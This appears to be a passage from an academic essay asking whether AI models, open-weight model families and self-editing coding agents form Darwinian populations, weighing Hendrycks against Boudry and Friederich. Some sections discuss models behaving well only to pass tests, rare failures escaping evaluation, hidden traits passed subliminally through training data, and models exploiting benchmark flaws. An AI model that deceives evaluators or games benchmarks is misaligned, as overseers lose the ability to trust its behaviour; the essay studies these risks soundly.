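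This test is stricter than Lewontin's. The causal clause rules out the tall people who have more children by accident, and the last clause rules out Brandon's example, in which children tend to be poorer than their parents. It is looser in another respect, because it counts information that a model leaves in a rival's product, even if the model has no offspring in any ordinary sense. Hendrycks applies it as a pass-or-fail test, without the graded scale of the 2009 book, though he treats the intensity of selection as a matter of degree. He says that anyone who thinks selection is negligible must argue that adaptation will be slow, that there will be few different agents and that there will be little competition. The last two correspond roughly to V and α, but his list omits copying fidelity, the fitness landscape and the role of luck.

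The clause about bias deserves more attention than he gives it. Hendrycks bases his general claims on the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is a parent's trait, w its number of offspring, w̄ the average number of offspring, and Δz the difference between its offspring's average trait and its own. The first part is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of offspring systematically differing from their parents.

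Suppose four models are scored on how much they flatter their users. Two score 4 and two score 6, so the average is 5. Customers like flattery, so developers build three successors from each model that scored 6 and only one from each model that scored 4. If the successors are exactly like their predecessors, six will score 6 and two will score 4, and the average rises to 5.5. But if developers also train every successor to score one point lower than its predecessor, the average falls to 4.5. Selection raises the average by half a point, but training lowers it by a full point, so the models become less flattering overall. Developers who correct faults in this way introduce the kind of bias that Hendrycks's third condition excludes. Selection may still be at work, but a trait it favours will spread only if selection is stronger than the correction.

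Hendrycks answers that competition limits what developers can correct. If removing a trait makes a model less popular, a rival can keep the trait and win. He therefore sees little use in distinguishing natural from artificial selection when the people choosing are under competitive pressure. On this view, nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. In support, he cites Godfrey-Smith's remark that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology.

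### Boudry and Friederich's reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems could meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that much follows from this, because the conditions do not specify where variants come from or who or what decides which of them reproduce. A wild population of wolves meets the conditions, and so does a kennel in which one person chooses every mating. Knowing that a population meets them is therefore not enough to place it in Godfrey-Smith's framework or to predict which traits will spread.

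They then place AI far from the paradigm for three reasons. Biological populations mostly move across a fitness landscape through small variations and recombinations, whereas a laboratory can replace a whole component or start a new design from scratch. Developers borrow from competitors as well as from their own earlier models, so lineages mix. Developers can also predict, imperfectly, what a change will do. Aircraft designers similarly learned partly by trial and error, but their knowledge of aerodynamics meant they didn't have to build every possible wing.

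OpenAI took seven years to get from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-5 in 2025, whereas Hendrycks imagines AI generations passing in minutes, with millions or billions in a human lifetime. Even counting the many releases between those two models, OpenAI's series is short compared with the 111 mutational steps that led to the logic function EQU in one Avida lineage. So few rounds of selection could hardly have built such complicated systems from small unplanned changes. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from what engineers and training did between releases.

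In the most important part of their reply, Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, the usual criterion for animals. Most house cats choose their own mates, so their domestication is incomplete. Many dog breeds, by contrast, are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive animals or kept them from mating. AI models are domesticated in this sense because people decide which ones to develop, approve and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving slightly different copies of itself.

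On their reading, Hendrycks starts with a definition of natural selection broad enough to include breeding and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection. Wild animals tend to be selfish because selfishness usually helps them leave descendants. Whether it helps a domesticated animal do so depends on what the breeder wants. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army might select AI systems for being lethal. But in these cases the danger comes from the breeder's aims, and selection need not produce selfishness when the breeder wants something else.

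Hendrycks might answer that market selection is blind even if each company plans carefully. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition made aviation safer, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. For example, the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI has many more uses than an aircraft and is harder to understand, but they point out that farmers selected crops for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They also mention potatoes that unexpectedly turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. That case is less reassuring, because the farmers fully controlled which potatoes they planted and still got a trait that nobody wanted.

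The reply contains two claims that need different evidence. One is that AI series are less Darwinian than wild populations because of leaps, borrowing and planning. The other is that people can select for traits unlike those that wild populations evolve, which could be true even of a population close to the paradigm. A maize breeder's plants may vary widely and pass on their differences faithfully, and the breeder may strictly limit which of them leave seed. The result will be maize that is well adapted to the breeder's wishes. Domestication alone is therefore no reason to give a population lower ratings.

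### Does directedness need its own axis?

Boudry and Friederich regard directedness as the most important difference between AI development and paradigm evolution, but it is not one of Godfrey-Smith's five parameters. They take it from Dennett's 2017 book *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, which adapts Godfrey-Smith's space to human culture. Dennett's axes include random versus directed search, bottom-up versus top-down design, and the degree of comprehension. Evolution that nobody plans or understands is in one corner of this space. Culture moves away from that corner when people stop copying habits without thinking and start revising them deliberately, as they do with legal codes and musical instruments. Dennett calls this the de-Darwinizing of culture, borrowing Godfrey-Smith's term.

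Direction works partly through parameters that the framework already has, and if it worked only through them, an extra axis would be unnecessary. Planned changes can add to V by introducing variants that accidents would rarely produce. They can also make a low C less of an obstacle, because an engineer who understands the goal can go straight to a design that small random steps would never reach. For instance, a programmer can write Avida's EQU function directly, without rewards for simpler functions along the way. Corrections to successors also affect H, as in the flattery example.

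Suppose two laboratories start from the same model and make ten modified versions each, with equally reliable copying, equally large differences among the versions and the same rule for choosing a winner. One laboratory makes its changes at random and 1 in 50 helps, while the other relies on its engineers' judgement and 1 in 5 helps. The chance of getting at least one improvement is about 18% in the first laboratory and 89% in the second. V, the amount of variation, is the same in both by any ordinary measure, and so are the other four parameters. The second laboratory does better because its engineers choose changes that are more likely to help, and none of the five parameters measures that.

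Selection directed by people is even harder to fit into the framework. An obedient dog may have more puppies because its owner prefers obedience, and a fast wolf may have more because it catches more deer. Both animals succeed because of their own features, so S can be equally high in both cases. Lowering S because a person did the choosing would treat a heritable trait as luck when a breeder favors it, but not when the same trait helps an animal in the wild.

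Directedness therefore belongs beside the five ratings as a separate observation and should not also lower V, C and S. Variation and selection can each be directed without the other. Plant breeders sometimes direct only selection, by irradiating seeds to cause random mutations and then choosing the best plants. AI laboratories direct both to some extent, but they understand what they are changing much less well than an aircraft designer does. They may know that a new training procedure raises a test score without knowing what it has changed inside the network.

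### Evidence from removing parts

Ablation experiments offer some evidence on C. In an ablation, researchers remove or alter one part of an AI system, keep the rest the same and measure how performance changes. In *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, independent researcher Theodor Spiro (2026) compared 935 such results from 161 publications with the effects of mutations in viruses, yeast, flies and other organisms. Spiro reports the following results for removing a component and for smaller changes, mostly to settings.

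| Type of change | Number | Harmful | Neutral | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a component | 568 | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| Changing a setting or variant | 213 | 51% | 32% | 17% (the remainder) |

The remaining 154 experiments replaced one component with another, and 72% of these replacements were harmful. Mutations in the organisms Spiro considers are beneficial only 1% to 6% of the time. He attributes the higher rate of beneficial changes in AI to researchers, who test changes they expect to be useful. Otherwise, he finds that the overall distribution of effects has a similar shape in AI and biology, with most effects small or moderate and a few very large. He therefore concludes that the shape depends on the fitness landscape and hardly at all on whether the search is blind or planned.

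The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Spiro had only summary statistics for most of the organisms and generated artificial data from them, so much of the match is between real AI results and reconstructed biological ones. He also says that the number describing the shape of the distribution of harmful effects, 0.65 for AI, falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is above that range. He acknowledges that tests on ordinary software give a similarly lopsided distribution. Any complicated machine might show the same pattern if someone removed parts from it.

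The share of beneficial changes is doubtful as well. Spiro gathered 140 results by hand and used a language model to extract the other 795. All 140 were removals, and none was beneficial. The roughly 74 beneficial removals in the whole set must therefore be among the 428 removals that the language model extracted, or about 17% of them. Spiro attributes the gap between the two sets to substitutions that improve performance, which the language model also picked up, but substitutions cannot explain a gap among removals. Either the papers he read himself were unusual or the extraction contained errors, and either way the 13% is uncertain.

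Even with perfect data, ablations would test only finished designs. Engineers have tuned the parts to work together, so removing one will usually do harm, but that harm is weak evidence about whether a series of small improvements leads from one design to a better one. Published results probably exaggerate the harm, because researchers like to show that each part of their system matters and may drop useless parts before writing the paper. Ablations also measure test performance, while fitness here depends on which designs and models developers build on next.

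Changes to settings are closer to the small steps that C is about, and a third of them made no difference. But the category "harmful" covers both a change that lowers a score by a tenth of a per cent and one that ruins the model, and C depends on the difference between them. The few very large effects in the data suggest that the landscape is steep in some places and smooth in others. A medium rating fits this evidence, though not very securely.

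### Better models and bigger businesses

A company's success can make one of its models look fitter than it is. If a company sold identical weights under two names, with one version preinstalled on millions of phones and the other available only on a website, the preinstalled version would have more users solely because of its distribution. Price depends on both the model and the company. A model that needs less computation is cheaper because of its own properties, whereas a discount paid for by investors would make any model cheaper. Brand resembles the good location that young possums get from their parents, because a successor may start with its predecessor's customers even if it is no better than a rival's model.

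Web browsers, one of Hendrycks's examples, show that such advantages can last a long time but still end. Microsoft made Internet Explorer necessary for some websites and prevented users from removing it. People abandoned it anyway as pages failed to work and its reputation declined, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Quality eventually decided the outcome, but the winning design spread partly through a competitor's product, since Microsoft turned to its Edge browser, which uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

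Users can also become attached to a model itself. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying customers within days because many had complained. The way a model talks to people is an intrinsic feature, so it counts towards S if it affects which models developers build on. Keeping an old model available is only persistence, because a model can stay in use for years without contributing to a successor, or contribute to several before it is retired.

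A model's popularity is only loosely connected to its reproduction. Sales bring in money that the company can spend on a quite different design, and a model that sells badly may supply ideas or data for one that sells well. Performance affects which recipes engineers keep, but a model's prospects also depend on its owner's money, customers and plans, so S is medium.

Changes at the top of the performance rankings are similarly weak evidence for α. Suppose the market grows from 100 units to 300 while a company's share falls from 60% to 40%. The company has lost its dominance, but its sales have doubled from 60 units to 120, so it can still pay for a successor. Competition over reproduction is strong only if one model having a successor prevents another model from having one. This is most likely inside a laboratory, where two research teams may want the same computers for the next large training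 run. Between laboratories, α is medium. Laboratories compete for customers, specialised chips and researchers, but the supply of all three can grow, and one company's success may help its rivals by showing them what works.

Here are the ratings for models as members, with directedness noted separately.

| Parameter | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| H | Medium | Code and recipes pass on accurately, but weights may start afresh and developers correct traits |
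| V | Medium | Competing models differ and new versions keep arriving, but there are few members |
| C | Medium | Many small changes have little effect, while some do great damage |
| S | Medium | Performance matters alongside distribution, price and brand |
| α | Medium; high within a laboratory | Large training runs are scarce, but markets can grow |
| Directedness | High | Engineers plan many of the changes and choose what to keep |

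If the trained models are the population's members and each is built from scratch, it is unclear whether they reproduce at all. This doubt matters more than any one rating, and it makes the series marginal in the narrow sense. A series that continues from existing weights meets the minimal conditions more clearly, and so does a population of recipes. Neither is near the paradigm, because their improvements come mostly from engineers and training, whereas those in Avida come from repeated selection.

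### Can breeders keep control?

Müller and colleagues distinguish breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. A laboratory's successive models fit the breeder scenario, because people decide which models get successors. Boudry equates the breeder scenario with domestication and the ecosystem scenario with going feral, the point at which systems reproduce without human supervision.

Müller and colleagues think the comparison with livestock is falsely reassuring. They argue that breeders have mostly selected for traits such as fur colour or the taste of milk, which do not affect people's ability to control an animal's reproduction. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people's control over animals depends on having more of it than the animals do. According to a figure caption in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news page from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN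 Centre for Ecological Research, selection for cognitive capacity "may erode control and weaken the alignment". Alignment here means the fit between a system's behaviour and human goals.

The history of dogs complicates the argument, since people did breed them for being easy to control. Boudry's own reply uses chess computers, which programmers have made stronger for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to switch off. He concludes that a wish for survival or dominance arises only if someone programs it or blind selection builds it up over thousands of generations, and not simply from greater ability.

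Chess computers show that ability can increase without any loss of control, but this may not hold for general-purpose models. Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program as having no conception of what it is or how it affects the world, and they expect developers to have strong reasons to build systems that have one. A system that understands how people test it could behave well in order to pass. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would already need a hidden selfish motive, so selection has not yet explained where the motive came from. This is a fair objection to a Darwinian explanation of deception, but it is less reassuring for developers, because a motive that arose in some other way would be just as hard for them to notice and breed out.

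Boudry put his case to the journal that had published the original paper. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) say that people must judge increasingly complex AI by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that usefulness and controllability can conflict. A breeder cannot select against a rare failure that does not appear before release. If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 independent tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing the fault, but ten million uses a day would produce about ten failures daily.

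Boudry thinks developers can deal with such faults after they appear, because laboratories respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. This would work for faults that people notice and that do limited damage at first. It would work less well for a trait that also makes a model more useful, because removing the trait would sacrifice some of that usefulness. Whether companies will remove such a trait depends on customers, regulators and competitors, and cannot be determined from the biological comparison.

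Regulators also need to know when a company no longer controls the breeding of its models. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but doubt that anyone can govern by it without measurable limits. They propose that risk assessments cover the whole system around a model as well as the model's abilities. For a laboratory's series of models, this would mean checking who can start a training run, who chooses the data and who approves a successor. A person could approve every release even if the company's models had made most of the earlier choices.

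## Families of open-weight models

When developers publish a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can modify the model and publish the result. Many people do this on Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of AI models, and they often record which model they started from. These records make parenthood easier to establish than in a laboratory's own series. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if its makers took another model's weights and then trained, compressed or combined them; using the same architecture or code is not enough. On this definition, the population consists of published models, and a model's parents are the ones that supplied its weights. A download creates another copy, but the model gains an offspring only when someone publishes a model made from that copy.

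### Four kinds of descent

Fine-tuning, adapters and quantisation each give a new model one parent, whereas merging gives it two or more.

When developers fine-tune models that were already fine-tuned, they produce a branching tree of models. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) formally defines this tree as having a pretrained model at its root and exactly one parent for every other model.

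An adapter leaves the parent's weights as they are and adds a small correction. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the corrected weights in one part of the network are

W = W₀ + sBA

where W₀ is the parent's grid of weights, s is a scaling factor, and B and A are two much thinner grids that training fills in. The number of columns in B, called the rank, limits how complicated the correction can be. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. An adapter published by itself cannot run unless the user also has the parent.

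Quantisation stores a model's weights less precisely, for example with 4 bits each instead of 16, to save memory. The result is close to a copy. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B with its parent by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights are identical apart from scale and near 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.998, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

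Merging combines the weights of several models, normally fine-tunes of the same base. One recipe starts from the base weights B and adds a fraction of each parent's changes:

W = B + λ₁(W₁ − B) + λ₂(W₂ − B)

If a weight is 1.0 in the base, 1.2 in one parent and 0.9 in the other, and both fractions are one half, the merged weight is 1.05.

Averaging of this kind reduces variation. If developers paired models at random and published only the averages, the variance of each weight would halve every round, falling to about 3% of the original after five. Nineteenth-century critics raised the same problem against Darwin, who had no good explanation for how inherited differences stay distinct. In practice the loss is smaller, because some merging methods randomly drop part of each parent's changes or choose between parents where they conflict, and new fine-tunes keep adding variation.

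### The Hugging Face family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They collected the models' metadata, structured labels that record details such as task, licence, languages and downloads. They also collected the model cards, longer descriptions that about two thirds of the models have. They linked parents to offspring using the labels that name a base model. One family, descended from IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. The original has 18 offspring, of which five are fine-tunes and the rest are quantised versions. Only two of the fine-tunes have offspring of their own.

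To compare relatives, the researchers used only fine-tuning links. They left out merges, which would have turned the trees into networks, and adapters and quantised models, which are much less likely to have offspring. This left 191,072 links. The trees contain almost 120 million pairs of siblings. The average fine-tune therefore has about 1,250 siblings, which is possible only because some parents have more than a thousand offspring. Most lines are short. About 21% of the fine-tunes have a recorded grandparent and 6% a great-grandparent, but a few lines reach nearly 40 generations.

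Laufer and colleagues measured the similarity between models by counting the terms in each model's metadata, giving rare terms more weight, and calculating the cosine similarity of the weighted counts. Two models that share unusual labels therefore score higher than two that share only common ones. The researchers found the same general pattern with two other text measures, and with model cards in place of metadata.

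Members of a family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But two siblings were on average more similar to each other than to their parent, the opposite of what random copying errors would produce. Suppose a parent has 100 traits and each of two offspring changes ten at random. Each offspring differs from the parent in ten traits, but they differ from each other in about 19, because they seldom change the same trait. If eight of the ten changes are instead the same in both offspring, the siblings differ in only four traits, while each still differs from the parent in ten. Laufer and colleagues concluded that change in these families is fast and directed.

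Some traits tended to change in a consistent direction. Licences changed on 15% of parent-offspring links, mostly from restrictive or commercial terms to permissive ones or copyleft, which requires modified versions to keep the same terms. The 20 most common licences can be ordered so that 84% of the changes go from an earlier licence to a later one. Google's Gemma licence comes first, but it requires anyone who shares a modified version to pass on the same agreement, so some of the changes away from it may breach it. Tasks changed on 23% of links, typically from basic ones such as feature extraction towards text generation and then classification. Offspring also tended to list fewer languages than their parents, often only English. Their model cards were about half as long, and about 30% contained phrases such as "automatically generated".

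These changes are in the models' descriptions and may not correspond to changes in the models themselves. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, or retrain it to behave quite differently without changing its labels. Record-keeping may also explain part of the resemblance between siblings. Software that fills in labels automatically will write similar ones for every model it produces, and siblings' labels include the name of their shared parent, which the parent's own labels do not.

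### What fast change does to heredity and variation

Laufer and colleagues interpret the drifts as responses to environmental pressure, such as a market for English-language products. But the Price equation has one term for selection and another for differences between parents and their offspring, and these drifts belong to the second. If every developer relaxed the parent's licence, permissive licences would spread even if they had no effect on how many offspring a model has. Showing selection would require comparing how many offspring permissive and restrictive models have, preferably using models from the same publisher.

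Fast change lowers H for the traits that change. If the rates stay constant down a line of descent, a licence survives five generations about 44% of the time and a task about 27%. By the earlier threshold calculation, if 15% of a type's offspring lose its trait and never regain it, the type needs a reproductive advantage of about 18% to persist. Selection could still act on such a trait, but only if the trait noticeably affected reproduction.

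Changes in the same direction add little to V, because they make offspring different from their parent but not very different from each other. If twenty fine-tunes all keep English and drop the parent's other languages, they have changed a lot without becoming more varied in language. V is still high, because developers work from many bases, train on different data for different purposes, and keep publishing new models.

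Other traits hardly ever change. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (Cebrian, 2026) uses the same dataset to trace vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Of 22,928 fine-tuning links from text-generating parents, only 50 led to a vision-language model. Fine-tuning from any kind of parent produced 1,063 links to vision-language models, and 1,005 of these came from parents that were already vision-language models. About 60% of all vision-language releases have no recorded parent. Cebrian compares this pattern with founder effects in biology, where a few individuals start a new population and their traits dominate it. One model from Naver accounts for 28% of the recorded fine-tuning within the vision-language group, and the top three models account for 49%. These two shares should be treated with some caution because the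 counts behind them imply about 1,480 links, not the 1,005 given elsewhere in the paper.

A medium rating for C is reasonable. Small adjustments within a task are easy, but a text model needs extra components and image data before it can process images, and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't supply them. The numbers don't measure how hard this conversion is, though, because developers who want a vision-language model may simply start from one that already works.

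### Ancestry in the weights

More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and nobody has to verify the labels that do exist. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore built a tool that samples a model's weights at fixed positions and compares them with those of 37 known base models. They tested it on 15 models whose makers had documented the parent elsewhere, and scored the results for 13. The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates in all 13 cases, and it confirmed none of 107 false pairings. Because the test was small, Bin Adil and Aamir claim only "no errors at this scale". The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Monarch-7B's recipe combined three parents in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29 when given the right candidates.

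H looks high for the weights. One fine-tune of Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, so close that the tool classified it as a quantised copy. But similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour, because fine-tuning is often meant to change behaviour a great deal with small adjustments.

Similar behaviour does not prove shared weights either. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's outputs, without starting from its weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) used only the weights to separate fine-tuned, merged and quantised descendants from distilled models, and their method did so completely in their benchmarks. Their results on public models are harder to generalise because the case study covered only ten. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) also warns that existing approaches can fail to tell models apart in many situations.

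Weights-based trees therefore miss, by design, any quirks that a model inherits through its training data.

### Hidden traits in lists of numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that people can miss this inheritance even when they inspect the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. Students based on GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as their favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned owls.

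The effect generally required teacher and student to have the same base model. One explanation is that when both start from the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's numbers also moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student acquires other traits as well. Hidden traits might then pass between members of one family but seldom between families.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is too fragile to be a stable channel. In one experiment, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in 50% after they trained a rank-32 LoRA adapter on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The share was only 22% at rank 256 and 10% at rank 512, and full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, didn't produce the effect. The effect also depended on the system prompt, a standing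 instruction that precedes the conversation. Without the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 13% of answers.

These results do not show what happened in the OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues used, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them. LoRA is also common enough in open-weight development that an effect confined to it could matter. But a trait that largely disappears when someone changes the prompt is poor material for cumulative selection, because it would have to survive further rounds of training by developers who use other settings and prompts.

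### When family trees become networks

A developer can fine-tune a Llama model on conversations that a Qwen model generated, merge the result with another Llama fine-tune, and publish the merged model. That model inherits its weights from two Llama parents and has also acquired traits from Qwen, an unrelated family, through horizontal transmission. Two developers can also train unrelated models on the same public dataset, which makes the models more alike even though neither descends from the other. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" when lineages mix in this way.

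Suppose models in family A become better at writing code than those in family B, and developers start to prefer A. If B's makers train it on A's outputs, B may catch up within a month, before A displaces it. Selection between the families then has little effect because the difference between them did not last, even though the coding skill has spread through both.

Bacteria also pass genes to unrelated neighbours, yet they evolve very effectively. Biologists can follow a gene for antibiotic resistance as it moves between lineages. For open-weight models, the equivalent might be a dataset, an adapter or a set of changes that developers merge into many different models. Such horizontal transmission is therefore good reason to doubt that whole model families compete as units, but less reason to doubt that selection occurs at all.

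Laufer and colleagues found that merges are much rarer than other kinds of descent, but they expect that nearly all models could end up in one connected network if merging becomes more popular. Text-generating models may be closer to that point than other models. Cebrian counts 11,594 merging links from text-generating parents, about half as many as the fine-tuning links. There are fewer merged models than merging links because each merged model has at least two parents. Neither count includes links through shared training data.

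### Room on the server and reasons for success

Unlike Tierra, where a reaper removed old programs to make room for new ones, Hugging Face has no such limit. Copying a weights file is easy, and an old model can remain available for years. The platform had 1.86 million models in July 2025 and, by Bin Adil and Aamir's count, 2.9 million repositories a year later. A hypothetical family with 186,000 models at the first date, or 10% of the total, that added 40,000 by the second would have 22% more members. Its share would still fall to 7.8%, because other families grew faster without displacing any of its models.

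Developers' time and computing power are scarcer than storage. Someone who spends a week fine-tuning one base model cannot spend that week on another. The ten largest families grew along S-shaped curves, with fast growth in the middle and slower growth later. Growth could have slowed because developers moved to newer bases, or because few interested people were left. α is low for storage and perhaps medium for developers' effort.

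S is hard to judge because popularity can be measured by downloads or by offspring. The most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' data detects explicit images, while the one with the most offspring is FLUX.1-dev, an image generator. A model can be very useful without being one that developers want to build on. Publicity also affects popularity. Models with a DOI, a permanent citation identifier, had 29 times as many downloads as those without. A DOI cannot improve a model, so the gap probably reflects visibility, trust in the publisher, and publishers' tendency to request DOIs only for models they take seriously.

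Cebrian's list of the most prolific vision-language parents allows a more direct comparison, between a model and a compressed version of it. Google's Gemma 3 4B has 51 recorded offspring in this group, and a 4-bit version that the fine-tuning software company Unsloth made and uploaded has 52. The compressed version may have done as well as the original partly because it needs less memory, which is an intrinsic advantage, and partly because people who use Unsloth's software find it first, which is closer to a possum's good location. Both kinds of cause seem common enough to make S medium.

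| Parameter | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| H | High for weights, medium for recorded traits | Fine-tunes stay close to their parents' weights, but labels and behaviour can change quickly |
| V | High | Many developers keep adding different models, though some changes go the same way |
| C | Medium | Small adjustments are easy within a task, but text models rarely become vision-language models |
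| S | Medium | Usefulness matters alongside publisher, software and visibility |
| α | Low for storage, medium for developers' effort | Old models need not disappear, but people can work on only a few |
| Directedness | High | Developers choose both the parent and the purpose of most changes |

Open-weight families meet the minimal conditions for a Darwinian population much more clearly than a series of models trained from scratch does. They are still far from paradigm cases because competition is weak and their lines of descent are short. Missing records probably make those lines look shorter than they are.

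### Many breeders or an ecosystem?

In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry object that the case for calling AI domesticated largely assumes central control. When weights are public, many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which models multiply, and this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select its models for docility, but platforms that use them may then select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and attackers may select for offensive ability.

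Boudry replies that domestication has usually involved many breeders. Medieval crop varieties and dog breeds came from many decisions, often unconscious, by people who wanted different things. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that AI systems will all converge on one selfish type. If someone breeds a model to be addictive, the harm comes from that person's aims, much as it does when a tobacco company designs a cigarette.

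This answer works well for traits that somebody wants, including harmful ones, but it is less convincing for traits that spread as a side effect of what people want. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that a deceptive language model has no stake in deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on whether it succeeds. That seems too strong for open-weight models. A model that exploits a flaw in a popular benchmark will look better than it is, so more developers may build on it. If the behavior survives fine-tuning, the model's descendants will have the same advantage. This can happen even if no developer wants a model that cheats and the model has no motive of its own.

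To test whether this is breeding or ecology, researchers could compare what developers say they want in a base model with the traits that predict its number of offspring. Counting the people involved will not answer the question. A close match would support Boudry. If the best predictors were traits that developers neither wanted nor noticed, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry would have the stronger case, especially if those traits persisted after people discovered them. Another test would track what happens when a publisher finds a serious fault and releases a corrected version. If developers control the breeding, most should switch to the new version, and the fault should become rare in later generations.

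Researchers could also measure what share of new models come from automated pipelines that choose a parent, modify it and publish the result without human review. This share would be an obvious candidate for the measurable limits that Rana and Singh want. Researchers can't calculate it from the family trees, which record each model's parent but not who or what chose it, or why. The trees also don't show how many private copies exist. If a publisher finds a fault in a model and deletes it from Hugging Face, people who have already downloaded it can still use it as a parent.

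## Evolutionary search over models and agents

Some researchers build variation, inheritance and selection into AI development on purpose. They write a program that keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of some, tests the copies and uses the scores to decide which to copy next. The program records every copy it makes, so these populations are easier to rate than a laboratory's models or the model families on Hugging Face.

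### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with a single coding agent and has it rewrite itself. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for most real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and then tests it.

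The first agent is a small Python program built around a language model. It has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round then has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the logs of the parent's test and proposes one improvement.
3. The parent receives this proposal as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
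4. The system tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The chance of becoming a parent depends on the share of test tasks an agent solves, p, and on how many working children it already has, n. Each agent gets a weight

w = s/(1 + n), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5)))

and the system draws parents in proportion to these weights. A childless agent that solves 50% of the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves 20%. Once the better agent has nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be chosen. Only an agent with a perfect score drops out of the draw.

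The members of this population are versions of the agent's code, and a version's parent is the version that edited its own code to produce it. Offspring inherit whatever code the parent left unchanged. Every agent calls the same language model, and the process never changes its weights, so offspring do not inherit the model. It is part of the scaffolding, as the host cell is for a virus. If the provider replaced the model, every agent would behave differently at once without any of them reproducing.

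The first agent solved 20% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of bugs in real Python projects, and after 80 rounds the best agent solved 50%. On the full version of Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained tools that show selected lines and replace short pieces of text, and they began to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

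Some of these changes also help with other language models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model used during evolution with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first SWE-bench agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%. With the same replacement on Polyglot, the first agent scored 35.6% and the evolved one 36.8%. They take both results as evidence that the improvements are general, but the second suggests that some of them mainly compensated for weaknesses of one language model.

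### Removing the archive or the self-editing

The researchers also ran versions of the system with one component missing or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-editing: the first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Greedy: always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

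The version without an archive is the most informative for a Darwinian reading. The same language models propose and write the changes, but it has only one line of descent, and a new agent replaces the old one whenever it works at all. Planned changes alone therefore achieved almost nothing, and most of the progress depended on having several candidates and favouring the better ones. This differs from a laboratory's series of models, where engineers and training produce most of the improvement between releases.

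The greedy version does select, but too narrowly. In the full system's SWE-bench run, the line leading to the best agent twice passed through a version that scored lower than its parent, as the line leading to EQU did in Avida. A search that builds only on the current leader would have abandoned both lines.

Self-editing matters because offspring inherit the code that they will use to produce their own offspring. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every edit. However, the figure was also 32.5% without the archive, so self-editing alone does not explain the gain. These results come from few runs, but three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap of about ten points between it and the weaker versions is unlikely to be chance, at least on that benchmark.

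### Do good parents have good descendants?

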